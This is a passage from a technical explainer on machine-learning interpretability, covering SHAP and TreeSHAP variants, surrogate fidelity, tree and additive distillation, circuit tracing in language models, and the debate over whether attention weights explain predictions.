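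*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) describes marginal scores as true to the model and conditional scores as true to the data. Marginal scores are the better choice for an engineer who wants to know whether a network uses the gender column, because conditional scores could assign gender a nonzero score even if the network never uses it. However, a marginal score of 0 doesn't show that the network is unbiased, since it may rely on another column that is closely related to gender. Conditional scores are more useful to a researcher who wants to know which measurements carry information about a disease.

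### Is TreeSHAP unreliable?

TreeSHAP is a fast way to calculate SHAP scores for decision trees and collections of trees. It doesn't run on neural networks, although it can explain a tree model trained to imitate one. Ras and colleagues call its explanations "unreliable" because it uses the conditional version, which gives credit to features that do not contribute to the prediction.

This criticism doesn't fit either variant of TreeSHAP. The interventional variant estimates marginal scores from a set of background rows. The path-dependent variant needs no background rows. When it reaches a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighted by how many training rows took each branch. Its designers meant this to approximate conditional scores. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* shows that it estimates neither conditional nor marginal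 scores, and that it gives a score of 0 to any feature the trees don't use.

The path-dependent variant has a serious fault because its scores depend on how the tree is arranged. If each warning sign is either fully present or absent, we can write the alarm as a tree that checks the first sign and then, if necessary, the second, or as one that checks them in the opposite order. Suppose that 40 of 100 training records have both signs, 40 have neither, 10 have only the first and 10 have only the second. We want to explain why the alarm is silent at (0, 0), when its average level is 0.6.

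In the tree that checks the first sign first, if we know only that this sign is absent, the program follows a branch where 10 of 50 records have the second sign, so the expected level is 0.2. If we know only that the second sign is absent, the program averages over both branches, and the expected level is 0.5. The Shapley formula then gives scores of (−0.45, −0.15). The other tree has the same output for every input, but its scores are (−0.15, −0.45). The marginal and conditional scores are (−0.3, −0.3) for both trees.

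Users can easily get the path-dependent variant without noticing. According to SHAP's documentation, versions since 0.47 automatically use the interventional variant if the user supplies background rows (the recommended number is 100 to 1,000) and the path-dependent variant otherwise. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) reports that the path-dependent variant is more widely used because it is efficient. The Field Guide's warning is therefore reasonable for that variant, though for a different reason, and anyone who wants marginal scores should supply background data.

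*Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision Tree Ensembles* (2021) objects that both variants can credit features on branches the input never reached. This matters if the explanation is meant to describe the path the input took. If it is meant to compare the input with other rows, crediting those features isn't an error, because the other rows may take those branches.

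### What the scores describe

LIME and KernelSHAP hide parts of one input, chosen by a particular sampling rule, and estimate how the model's output changes. They use only the model's inputs and outputs, so their scores can't show a network's internal steps.

These explanations also don't identify causes in the world. A high score for "savings" in a loan model shows that the model responds to the number in that column, but not that larger savings would make the applicant more likely to repay. The applicant also can't tell from the score how much more to save, because the calculation may have replaced several columns at once.

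A dishonest developer can also build a discriminatory model that looks fair in SHAP and LIME explanations, as Popoola and Sheppard (2026) report in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

### Different answers from one run to the next

Because the samples are random, two runs on the same input can give different explanations. Patel measured this for 120 people in a census dataset, using a random forest that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Across repeated runs, LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than KernelSHAP. However, KernelSHAP ran the model on about 60,000 inputs per explanation (1,500 combinations of features with 40 background rows each), while LIME used only 5,000 altered inputs.

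Patel also replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age group, using six sets of age groups, without retraining the model. The KernelSHAP score for age changed by more than the usual variation between runs in all six cases, but LIME's unscaled coefficient did so in only two. In the other four, a user who ran LIME once before and once after the change could have mistaken random variation for an effect of the grouping. LIME's R² stayed almost constant throughout, so checking the fit would not have revealed these changes.

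KernelSHAP's explanations can also vary considerably between runs. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that confidently refused a loan. In one run, the three most important features were the credit amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In another, for the same network and applicant, they were savings, the state of the current account and credit history. An applicant who wanted to improve her chances would have received entirely different advice. The researchers chose a striking example, but they found substantial changes in the top features across several datasets and types of model, even for confident predictions.

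They used 100 background rows, as is common in SHAP's official tutorials, and five runs per explanation. Hwang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which using 1,000 rows instead of 100 made the scores more stable but took more computation. Summarising the background data as a few typical rows also reduced the variation, but the scores could then differ sharply from those computed from the full training data.

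The simplest precaution is to repeat the explanation with different random samples and report how much it varies. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) measures this for LIME by averaging the rank correlation between every pair of runs, so a value of 1 means every run ranked the image regions in the same order. Runs can agree even when the surrogate is inaccurate. With all four masks, LIME gives the same coefficients for the alarm every time, but with the smaller weights it still predicts a level of 0.67 when neither sign is present.

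## Replacing the whole network with a readable model

LIME, anchors and SHAP explain one prediction at a time, but an engineer who has to approve a whole network needs to know how it behaves on every kind of input it will receive. Model translation, the other branch of distillation, trains a single readable model to imitate the network across an entire dataset:

1. Collect inputs, such as training examples without their labels, new unlabelled data or artificial examples.
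2. Run the network on each input and use its output as the label.
3. Train a readable surrogate on those labels.
4. Measure fidelity on inputs held back from training.
5. Read the surrogate.

Engineers use much the same procedure to compress a large network into a small, fast one, which may be no easier to read. Ras and colleagues put both uses under model translation, but the two aims can conflict. If the copy correctly classifies photographs that the network gets wrong, it is more useful as a fast classifier but less useful as an explanation, because it doesn't reproduce the errors that most need explaining.

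### A fidelity figure needs a set of inputs

For a network f that outputs a class, the fidelity of a surrogate g is the probability that the two agree on an input x drawn from a distribution D:

fidelity(g) = P_{x∼D}[g(x) = f(x)]

For numerical outputs, researchers often report the typical size of the difference instead. Either way, the result depends on D. If the alarm's two signs vary evenly between 0 and 1, the sum x1 + 2·x2 reaches 1 on three quarters of the inputs, so the alarm is at exactly 1 for 75% of them. A surrogate that always answers 1 therefore has a fidelity of 75%, although it ignores both signs and explains nothing. (R² exposes this surrogate, because it compares the errors with those of always answering the average, about 0.92. The surrogate's R² is −0.2.)

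Now suppose the surrogate only has to predict whether the alarm is at its maximum. A tree with two questions predicts yes if the second sign is at least 0.5. Otherwise, it predicts yes only if the first sign is at least 0.5.

| Inputs | Fidelity of always answering yes | Fidelity of the two-question tree |
|---|---|---|
| Both signs anywhere from 0 to 1 | 75% | 87.5% |
| Each sign absent or fully present | 75% | 100% |
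| Both signs between 0 and 0.3 | 0% | 100% |
| Both signs between 0.3 and 0.5 | 94% | 6% |

The tree is nearly always wrong about medium signs, because two signs of 0.4 add up to 1.2 but neither passes the tree's test. The overall figure of 87.5% doesn't show this. A useful fidelity report would describe the inputs, give the score of the best constant answer, and break the result down by input type.

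### Decision trees

In 1996 Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, published an algorithm called Trepan, which turns a network into a decision tree. Ordinary tree-building programs run short of data, because every question divides the examples among more branches and the lowest questions may depend on only a handful. Trepan can generate more examples that satisfy the conditions on a branch and label them by running the network. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 examples before choosing each question. It extends the tree at the node n with the highest value of

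reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the estimated proportion of inputs that arrive at n. The tree therefore grows first where many inputs arrive and it still disagrees with the network.

A Trepan question can test whether at least m of n conditions are true. If each of the alarm's two signs is always either absent or fully present, one question is enough: is at least one sign present?

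| Task | Network accuracy | Accuracy of an ordinary tree | Accuracy of Trepan's tree | Fidelity of Trepan's tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The trees were also short. For protein-coding DNA, Trepan's had about 10 questions and the ordinary tree had 155.

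On promoters, Trepan's tree agreed with the true labels more often than with the network. Only two answers are possible, so when the tree and the network disagree, exactly one is right. The figures imply that only the tree was right on nearly 6% of the test examples, and only the network on nearly 9%. The tree is a decent classifier, but it mispredicts the network's answer on one example in seven.

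Trepan also draws each feature's value separately when it generates examples, so some combinations may never occur in reality. Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity on real test examples, which is a fairer test than using generated ones.

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, let each question use all the features at once. At node i, the probability of taking the right-hand branch is

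p_i(x) = σ(β(x·w_i + b_i))

Here w_i is a filter with one weight per feature, b_i is a constant, β sets how sharp the decision is, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Each leaf holds a fixed set of class probabilities. The tree uses the leaf the input is most likely to reach, and the filters along the path to that leaf are the explanation. One node with weights of 1 and 2 and a constant of −1 identifies exactly when the alarm reaches its maximum, which the two-question tree cannot do.

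A soft tree with eight levels of questions reached 94.45% accuracy on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, when trained on the true labels, and 96.76% when trained on a mixture of the true labels and a network's predictions. The network reached 99.21%. On positions from the game Connect 4, learning from a network raised the tree's best accuracy from 78.63% to 80.60%.

These accuracies also limit the tree's fidelity to the network. The two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which is at most 4.03% of the test digits. They must disagree on at least 2.45%, the difference between their error rates. So they agree on 96% to 97.5% of the digits, even though Frosst and Hinton describe the tree as working in a completely different way. They suggest using the tree in place of the network. The tree then explains each decision exactly, because it makes the decisions,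 but if the network stays in use, the tree is only an imitation of it.

A soft tree is also harder to read than an ordinary one, because its filters over an image are pictures that someone has to interpret. This weakens one of Ras and colleagues' reasons for preferring trees to heatmaps, which is that trees give objective rules. One filter in a smaller tree was fairly clear, since it only had to distinguish 3 from 8 and responded to the areas that would close the loops of an 8.

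Finding a good tree from a network's inputs and outputs alone can be computationally hard. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) presents a faster algorithm that also uses the network's internal structure. Trepan doesn't need access to that structure, so it can imitate any classifier that can be queried.

### Additive models

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, use a surrogate that adds up one curve per feature:

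F̂(x) = h₀ + h₁(x₁) + … + h_p(x_p)

Training fits the curves to the network's scores by minimising the average squared difference. Each curve covers a feature's whole range, so it gives the reader more information than a single attribution.

For the alarm with evenly spread inputs, the second sign's curve rises by 0.5 until the sign reaches 0.5, then stays flat. The first sign's curve rises by 0.25 over its whole range. Both curves are correct on average, but they can't represent the fact that one strong sign makes the other unnecessary. The best additive surrogate accounts for 68% of the variation in the alarm level, and it predicts a level of 0.33 when neither sign is present.

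Tan and colleagues tested how interactions between features affect the surrogate, using networks that had learned known formulas. The surrogate's typical error was about 0.08 when the formula had no interactions and 0.35 when it did. One of the added terms was x1·x2, with both features between −1 and 1. This term averages out to zero, so the curve for x2 did not change, and a reader could not have told from it that the interaction existed.

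On real data, the results varied with the task. On a credit dataset, the network scored 79.4 and the additive surrogate 79.5 on AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks cases, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. A bank could probably have used the additive model from the start, in line with the Field Guide's advice to look for a simpler algorithm. For bike rentals, however, the network's typical error was 0.38 and the surrogate's was 0.98, probably because the time of day affects rentals differently on working days and weekends, which separate curves cannot capture.

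Evidence also suggested that the curves described the network rather than just the data. The researchers trained a network on pneumonia patients' measurements, which doctors had grouped into ranges. They gave the surrogate only the ungrouped measurements, but its curves still had steps at the range boundaries.

### Automata, part graphs and rules

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a list of numbers, called its state, after each item. A finite automaton also updates its state after each item, but it has a limited number of possible states. For example, two states are enough to recognise strings with an even number of a's. Ras and colleagues describe a method by Hou and Zhou that groups similar network states and treats each group as one state of an automaton. The method applies only to recurrent networks that choose between two classes.

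Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, build the automaton by looking for mistakes in it. Their program proposes an automaton and compares it with a rough one made by dividing the network's states into regions. When the two disagree about a sequence, the program runs the network on that sequence to see which is wrong. If the proposed automaton is wrong, the program uses the sequence as a counterexample to revise it. If the rough one is wrong, the program divides the regions more finely.

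Every counterexample is a real disagreement with the network, but agreement between the two automata does not prove that either matches the network. Some automata can grow to more than 30,000 states, far too many to read, unless the user sets a limit. Weiss and colleagues applied the method to networks with 100% accuracy on both training and test sequences and found that some had not learned the intended rule. The method also produced sequences that these networks misclassified.

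For image networks, Ras and colleagues describe graphs by Zhang and colleagues in which each node stands for a pattern, such as part of an object, and each edge connects patterns that are active together or next to each other. Such a graph shows what the network has learned to detect but does not classify images, so fidelity in the usual sense doesn't apply. For text, Murdoch and Szlam score the words in a recurrent network's input, pick out phrases with high scores, and use them as rules in a simple classifier. Users can check this classifier's predictions against the network's.

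### High fidelity on familiar data

Held-out inputs usually come from the same source as the ones used to train the surrogate. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested new kinds of input. They simplified parts of transformers instead of training separate surrogates, and checked whether the simplified model still matched the original's predictions.

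The first task was matching brackets. A two-layer transformer learned from 200,000 sequences containing 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. It then had to predict closing brackets whose opening brackets were at least ten positions back. It was perfect on familiar patterns of opening and closing brackets, nearly perfect on unfamiliar ones, and about 75% accurate on sequences nested more deeply than those in training.

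The model locates the matching bracket using its second layer's attention, which compares lists of 32 numbers. To simplify it, the researchers kept only the few directions in which these lists varied most. With four directions, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time on familiar patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model's predictions often differed. With eight directions, the simplified model still did poorly at depths of 11 and 12, where the original succeeded.

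Someone who studied these simplified models would have underestimated the network. Another simplification forced all the attention onto one bracket. The resulting model matched the original well on every test except deeper nesting, where it did slightly better, so someone who studied it would have overestimated the network there.

The second task was predicting the next character in computer code. Friedman and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on Java functions and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go as well. They simplified one attention head (a component that selects which earlier characters to use) at a time and measured how often the simplified model agreed with the original, counting only characters that the original predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently lower in the new languages, and the gap was largest for names that had already appeared in the function. Simplifying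 one head reduced agreement on these names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the new languages. Java functions with deeper nesting showed no discernible gap, so a test on new data does not always reveal a difference.

The gap probably arises because the simplification keeps the directions that vary most in familiar data, and a direction that varies little there may still be essential for more deeply nested brackets. Fitting the simplified model to more varied data might reduce the gap, but could still miss important directions that vary little. The models were small, so the gaps may differ in size in larger ones.

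### Readable components inside a language model

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have since replaced much larger parts of a language model. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced all the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has a very large set of units and activates only a few at a time. The units at layer ℓ read the model's internal values x^ℓ, and the units up to that layer together rebuild the MLP's output:

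a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ·x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{ℓ′≤ℓ} W_dec^{ℓ′→ℓ}·a^{ℓ′}

JumpReLU sets activations below a threshold to zero. Training learns the two sets of weights W by minimising the difference between ŷ^ℓ and the real output y^ℓ, plus a penalty for active units. The researchers then label units by looking at the texts that activate them. One unit might respond to the word "digital", and another might make the model more likely to name a sport.

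The largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model had 10 million units, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable model, had 30 million units and an error of 21.7%. When the transcoder replaced the small model's MLPs, the model chose the same next token as before in 50% of cases. The researchers tested only tokens that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, and including easy tokens would probably have raised this figure.

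To explain a particular answer, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for that prompt. They measure the error at each layer and add it back as a constant, so that y^ℓ = ŷ^ℓ + e^ℓ. They also freeze the attention patterns at their values from the original run. The local model's outputs then match the original model's exactly. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* also distinguishes a full replacement from a local one that adds the error back.

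This exact match is not evidence that the explanation is right, because the correction guarantees a match. Even the surrogate that always outputs 1 matches the alarm at (0, 0) once we add an error of −1.

The result is a graph of which units influenced which others and the output. The errors appear as nodes that affect later units but have no inputs, so nobody can trace where they came from. When Claude refused a scrambled-spelling request for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace the refusal back to those words. Freezing the attention patterns hides other steps. When Claude correctly chose "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph did not show how Claude had picked 1945.

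The transcoder may also take shortcuts that the model does not. For a question about the capitals of Croatia and Denmark, separate transcoders for each layer gave a seven-step chain through units for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version collapsed that chain into units at the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but it would be unfaithful if the model builds up its answer over several layers.

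### What would refute a surrogate

Ras and colleagues call the explanation of a distilled model a hypothesis about why the network assigned a label. The evidence needed to refute it depends on the claim. If the claim is that the surrogate always behaves like the network, one disagreement is enough. For example, a surrogate that uses only the first sign may match the alarm on every record where both signs occur, but a test with only the second sign present refutes it. If the claim is 95% fidelity on a certain kind of input, a fresh sample of that kind could refute it, but a single disagreement could not.

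A claim about one feature should be tested by changing that feature in the network's input. In the credit data, Tan and colleagues expected the network's score to fall as more months passed since an applicant opened their most recent credit account, but the surrogate's curve rose. They then ran the network with this feature set to a range of values for every applicant, and the score rose for 70% of applicants. This result supported the surrogate's claim about the average effect, but would have refuted a claim that the score rises for every applicant.

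A surrogate can match a network's outputs without working in the same way, so testing a claim about the network's internal steps requires intervening inside the network. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed units in the original model and checked whether later units changed as the graph predicted. Across many pairs of units, the graph's influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. One layer after a change, the local replacement model also responded much like the original, but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

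For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku showed one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. When the researchers suppressed the units for the 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. If suppressing the units for the 9 had likewise made it add 6 to 6, it would have answered 92, but it answered 91. The tests support the separate pathways but not the idea that the model adds the remaining digit to itself.

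## Reading attention weights as an explanation

A network with attention computes a weight for every word of the input each time it runs, so its user can get a heatmap by printing the weights. Other heatmaps and surrogates take extra work on a trained network, such as a backward pass, a series of altered inputs or a second round of training. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether an attention heatmap explains the network's output.

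### Scores, weights and values

Attention combines several vectors into one. Suppose a network is translating from English into Dutch. It has already turned each English word into a vector and now has to produce the next Dutch word. The attention step works as follows:

1. Compare a query vector q, which represents the state of the translation so far, with a key vector k_i for each English word. A common score is s_i = q·k_i / √d, where d is the number of entries in each vector.
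2. Use softmax to turn the scores into weights α_i that add up to 1.
3. Multiply each word's value vector v_i by its weight and add up the results: o = Σ_i α_i·v_i

The later layers receive o. If the sentence has two words with scores of 2.2 and 0, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Attention weights are different for every input, unlike the network's parameters, which people also call weights. Many older networks use the same vector as key and value and compute the scores with a small extra layer, but they use the same softmax and sum.

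For a whole translation, the weights form a grid with a row for each Dutch word and a column for each English word. Darker cells mean larger weights, so the row for "hond" might be darkest under "dog". Ras and colleagues count this as an intrinsic explanation because the network produces the weights as part of its normal operation. Engineers can inspect them during training and may spot an undesirable correlation, although the grids become cumbersome to check for long inputs.

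The Field Guide also suggests that the heatmap shows whether each weight is positive or negative. Softmax weights are never negative, so a word that counts against the output can also have a large weight. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a review that praised a film but regretted that it wasn't available on home video. The words with the highest weights were "great", "too" and "bad".

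### Different weights, same output

Suppose a text has two words and both have the value vector (3, 1). With attention weights of (0.9, 0.1), the output is 0.9·(3, 1) + 0.1·(3, 1) = (3, 1). With weights of (0.1, 0.9), it is also (3, 1). The two heatmaps would highlight different words, but the rest of the network receives the same vector and makes the same prediction.

The same thing could happen in an alarm with attention. If each sign's value is the alarm level it would set alone, both values are 1 at (1, 1), and the alarm is at 1 whatever the weights are. So weights of (0.9, 0.1) would not mean the first sign mattered nine times as much as the second.

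Attention weights can also mislead when the values differ in size. If the values are the single numbers 1 and 20, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give contributions of 0.9 and 2, so the word with the smaller weight contributes more than twice as much. One remedy, which *Order in the Court* (2021) attributes to Kobayashi and colleagues, is to consider the size of the vectors as well as the weights. Even then, the later layers may discard much of what they receive.

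### The case against attention

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the predictions. They mainly tested networks with a recurrent encoder, which reads the text in both directions and produces one vector per word, followed by a single attention layer.

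In "Attention is not Explanation", Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient and by how much deleting the word changed the output. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDB film reviews, attention had an average correlation of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with deletion. On newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, its correlation with gradients was only about 0.1. Gradients and deletion generally agreed much better with each other.

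Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither gradients nor deletion gives the true importance of a word, and that the many irrelevant words in a long text may lower τ. But this noise probably doesn't fully explain the low correlation, because the correlation on film reviews rose to about 0.65 when the encoder processed each word separately. A recurrent encoder mixes information from the whole text into every word's vector, so a weight on the vector for "waste" is not a weight on that word alone.

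To test alternative weights, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network and its word vectors fixed and changed only the attention weights. For each text, they searched for weights α̃ that were as different as possible from the original α:

maximise JSD(α̃, α) while the prediction changes by at most 0.01

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that don't overlap. The search often came close to this maximum. For one negative review, the original heatmap highlighted "waste" and the alternative highlighted "was", but the network's output was 0.01 with both. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Changing the weights did affect predictions for patients whom the network classified as diabetic from their hospital records, probably because a few words in the records were decisive.

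Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether the vectors with the highest attention weights matter most to the later layers. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and ran the rest of the network again. One type of network used attention to combine sentences, usually ten or fewer. In 84% to 90% of the test texts, depending on the dataset, neither removing the highest-weighted sentence nor removing a random one changed the decision. When only one of these removals changed the decision, it was usually that of the highest-weighted sentence. On questions from Yahoo Answers, only removing the highest-weighted sentence changed the decision in about 9% of the texts, and only removing the random sentence did so in about 1%.

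Serrano and Smith also removed items one after another until the decision changed. In all 16 networks with an encoder, ranking the items by gradient needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as ranking them by attention did. In networks without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. These results suggest that attention is a rough guide to importance, and a worse one when an encoder has already mixed information from different words.

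### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. They also argued that attention can provide one explanation among several. The second point is reasonable when a text contains several clues that are each enough for the prediction, because an explanation that names one of them is incomplete but not false.

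They therefore trained a whole network a to imitate the predictions of an original network b while using different attention. Its training minimised

TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ·KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

TVD measures the difference between the two predictions, KL measures the difference between the two sets of weights, and λ sets how much the difference in weights counts. On film reviews, one such network had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original, although the average divergence between their weights was 0.615. Wiegreffe and Pinter found that choosing weights separately for each text makes attention seem much easier to change than it is, but they accept that their result should worry anyone who wants one true, faithful explanation.

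"Attention is not not Explanation" defends attention mainly by testing a network's attention weights in a simpler network that processes each word separately. On film reviews, the simpler network scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.905 with the original network's weights. It scored only 0.700 with weights from a network trained to have different attention. The original weights clearly pick out informative words. However, this result partly reflects the film reviews themselves, and it doesn't establish that the original network relied on those words. The network with different attention classified reviews just as well, even though its weights worked poorly in the simpler network.

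Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether the networks needed attention. Forcing the weights to be equal lowered the F1 score from 0.964 to 0.960 on one set of news articles and from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes records. They dropped the news datasets from further tests, since attention can hardly explain the predictions of a network that does almost as well without it.

### Does the answer depend on the task?

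Vashishth and colleagues extended this check to tasks with two texts, such as a news article and a question about it. When a network classifies a single text, each word's score depends only on that word's vector and a fixed vector learned in training. They argue that attention in this case works like a gate that lets more or less of each word through. With two texts, the scores also depend on the second text. The table compares their results with the correlations Jain and Wallace found on the same datasets.

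| Task | Correlation of attention with gradients | Accuracy change with equal weights in training and testing | Accuracy change with weights shuffled in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | −0.8 points | −5.1 points |
| News topics (AG News) | 0.35 to 0.42 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 0.36 to 0.42 | −41.8 | −41.0 |
| Questions about news articles (CNN) | 0.20 | −30.8 | −54.8 |

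Vashishth and colleagues conclude that attention weights reflect the network's reasoning in tasks with two texts but not in those with one. The large drops in accuracy with equal weights show that the two-text networks need attention, but their design explains this need more simply. In the basic design, the classifier receives only a weighted sum of vectors from one text, and the other text affects the result only through the weights. Equal weights therefore cut off the other text. On SNLI, accuracy fell to about 34%, close to chance for three possible answers.

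The correlations also count against their conclusion. Attention was essential for answering questions about news articles, but its agreement with gradients was the weakest in the table. A network can depend on its attention weights as a whole even if the highest weight doesn't mark the most important word.

### Many layers and many heads

Transformers use attention in every layer, and each layer has several heads with separate weights. LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small language model, has 16 layers of 32 heads, so a single prompt produces 512 grids of weights. When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the weights in transformers, performance fell on every type of task they tried, including classifying single texts. These models clearly depend on their attention weights, but it is harder to tell which words a weight refers to.

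Suppose that, after one layer, 70% of the information in the vector at "bank" comes from the earlier word "river" and 30% from "bank" itself. In the next layer, a head gives a weight of 0.8 to the vector at "bank" and 0.2 to the vector at "river", which still contains only information from "river". The heatmap for this head highlights "bank", but "river" supplies 0.2 + 0.8·0.7 = 0.76 of the information the head combines.

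One remedy is to trace attention back through all the layers. Abnar and Zuidema do this by treating attention as flow through a network of pipes. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that their scores agree better with gradient and deletion scores than a single layer's weights do. Tracing weights alone still leaves out the size of the value vectors and the changes that other layers make to them.

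Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Explain't* that by the middle layers of a transformer, a word's vector was much less similar to its starting vector. Attention heatmaps also still looked linguistically sensible after the researchers shuffled the words' vectors or added noise to the attention scores. They give few figures for these findings, and a vector can change a lot while still carrying information about its word. But the noise test suggests that a sensible-looking heatmap is weak evidence of faithfulness.

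Heads also tend to give a lot of weight to the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens mean, a pattern researchers call an attention sink. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, measured how the average weight in LLaMA-3.2-1B changes with distance. A token 95 positions back received 87% less weight than one 5 positions back. A token 100 positions back, which was at the start of the text in their samples, received about 3.7 times as much weight as the one 5 positions back.

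### Tests on language models

Dangal and Shakya also tested whether a model predicts better when it gives more attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which may help it keep track of context. They added a constant to these tokens' scores before softmax, which raised the tokens' average attention weight by 16% to 24% at a distance of 5 tokens. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B did not improve, a larger LLaMA model seemed to get slightly worse, and the effects on OPT-1.3B roughly cancelled out.

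They conclude that attention is largely descriptive and that these words contribute through the information in their vectors. The experiment is limited because they changed every head in every layer at once and did not confirm that the weight increased at the longer distances where they measured the effect on predictions. A few important heads could still behave differently from the average.

In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) found evidence that some attention heads are much more informative than others. They gave Phi-3.5-mini a report on an American football game and asked for the length of a player's shortest field goal. One head gave high weights to the lengths of his three field goals, while two others highlighted apparently unrelated parts of the report.

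Their method, AT2, learns how far to trust each head. The score of a source i, such as a word or sentence in the prompt, is

τ_i = Σ_ℓ Σ_h θ_ℓh · A_ℓh(i)

where A_ℓh(i) is the attention that head h in layer ℓ gives to the source, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and θ_ℓh is the learned coefficient for that head. To learn the coefficients, the program hides random sets of sources in 2,000 training examples, 32 times each, and measures how the probability of the model's answer changes.

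Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on new examples by hiding the five highest-scoring sources and measuring the drop in the answer's log-probability. They also hid random sets of sources and checked whether the scores predicted which sets had the largest effects. On Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, AT2 did about as well as a LIME-like linear surrogate fitted separately to each example. Simply averaging all the heads was less accurate, and on Phi-3.5-mini it did quite badly.

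Attention weights in these models contain information about which words matter, but the researchers had to remove words to find out which heads were reliable. Coefficients from general examples worked almost as well as coefficients from the task itself, although each model needs its own set.

### Evidence for a claim of importance

An attention weight shows how much of the vector at one position a particular head passed on at one step. Stronger claims need further evidence:

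| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The head passed on a lot of information from this position | The weight and the size of the value vector |
| The prediction depended on what the head took from this position | A change in the output after setting the weight to zero and rescaling the others |
| The prediction depended on this word | A larger change after removing or replacing the word than after doing the same to comparable words |
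| The head matters for this task | A drop in performance on many inputs after disabling the head |

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) calls disabling attention heads the strongest available way to establish causes inside a network. It also warns that doing so can put the network into an unfamiliar state, and that one head may have several functions.

*Order in the Court* mentions that Bastings and Filippova asked why researchers should try to make attention faithful when other methods already measure the importance of inputs. One reason is speed, even if a claim about a word still needs a removal test. Once AT2 has learned its coefficients, scoring an answer takes less than half the time of one run of the model, while a surrogate of similar quality needs at least 32 runs. But learning the coefficients takes about 64,000 runs, enough for 2,000 such surrogates,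 so someone who wants to explain a single answer would do better to remove words from the prompt and run the model again.

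## Training a network to explain itself

Training usually rewards a network only for its output, so attention weights that make a misleading heatmap cost the network nothing. Joint training adds a second demand. The network has to produce an explanation as well as an answer, and the training objective scores both:

L = L_prediction + λ·L_explanation

The first term measures the error in the output. The second measures a property of the explanation that depends on the design, such as its difference from a sentence a person wrote or the length of a selected passage. The weight λ sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training, while a large λ improves the explanation score but makes the network less accurate. In the Field Guide, Ras and colleagues put their weight α on the prediction loss instead, so a larger α favours accuracy.

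Training a network to explain itself requires a program to score its explanations. No program can measure faithfulness directly, so every design scores a proxy.

### One output, many explanations

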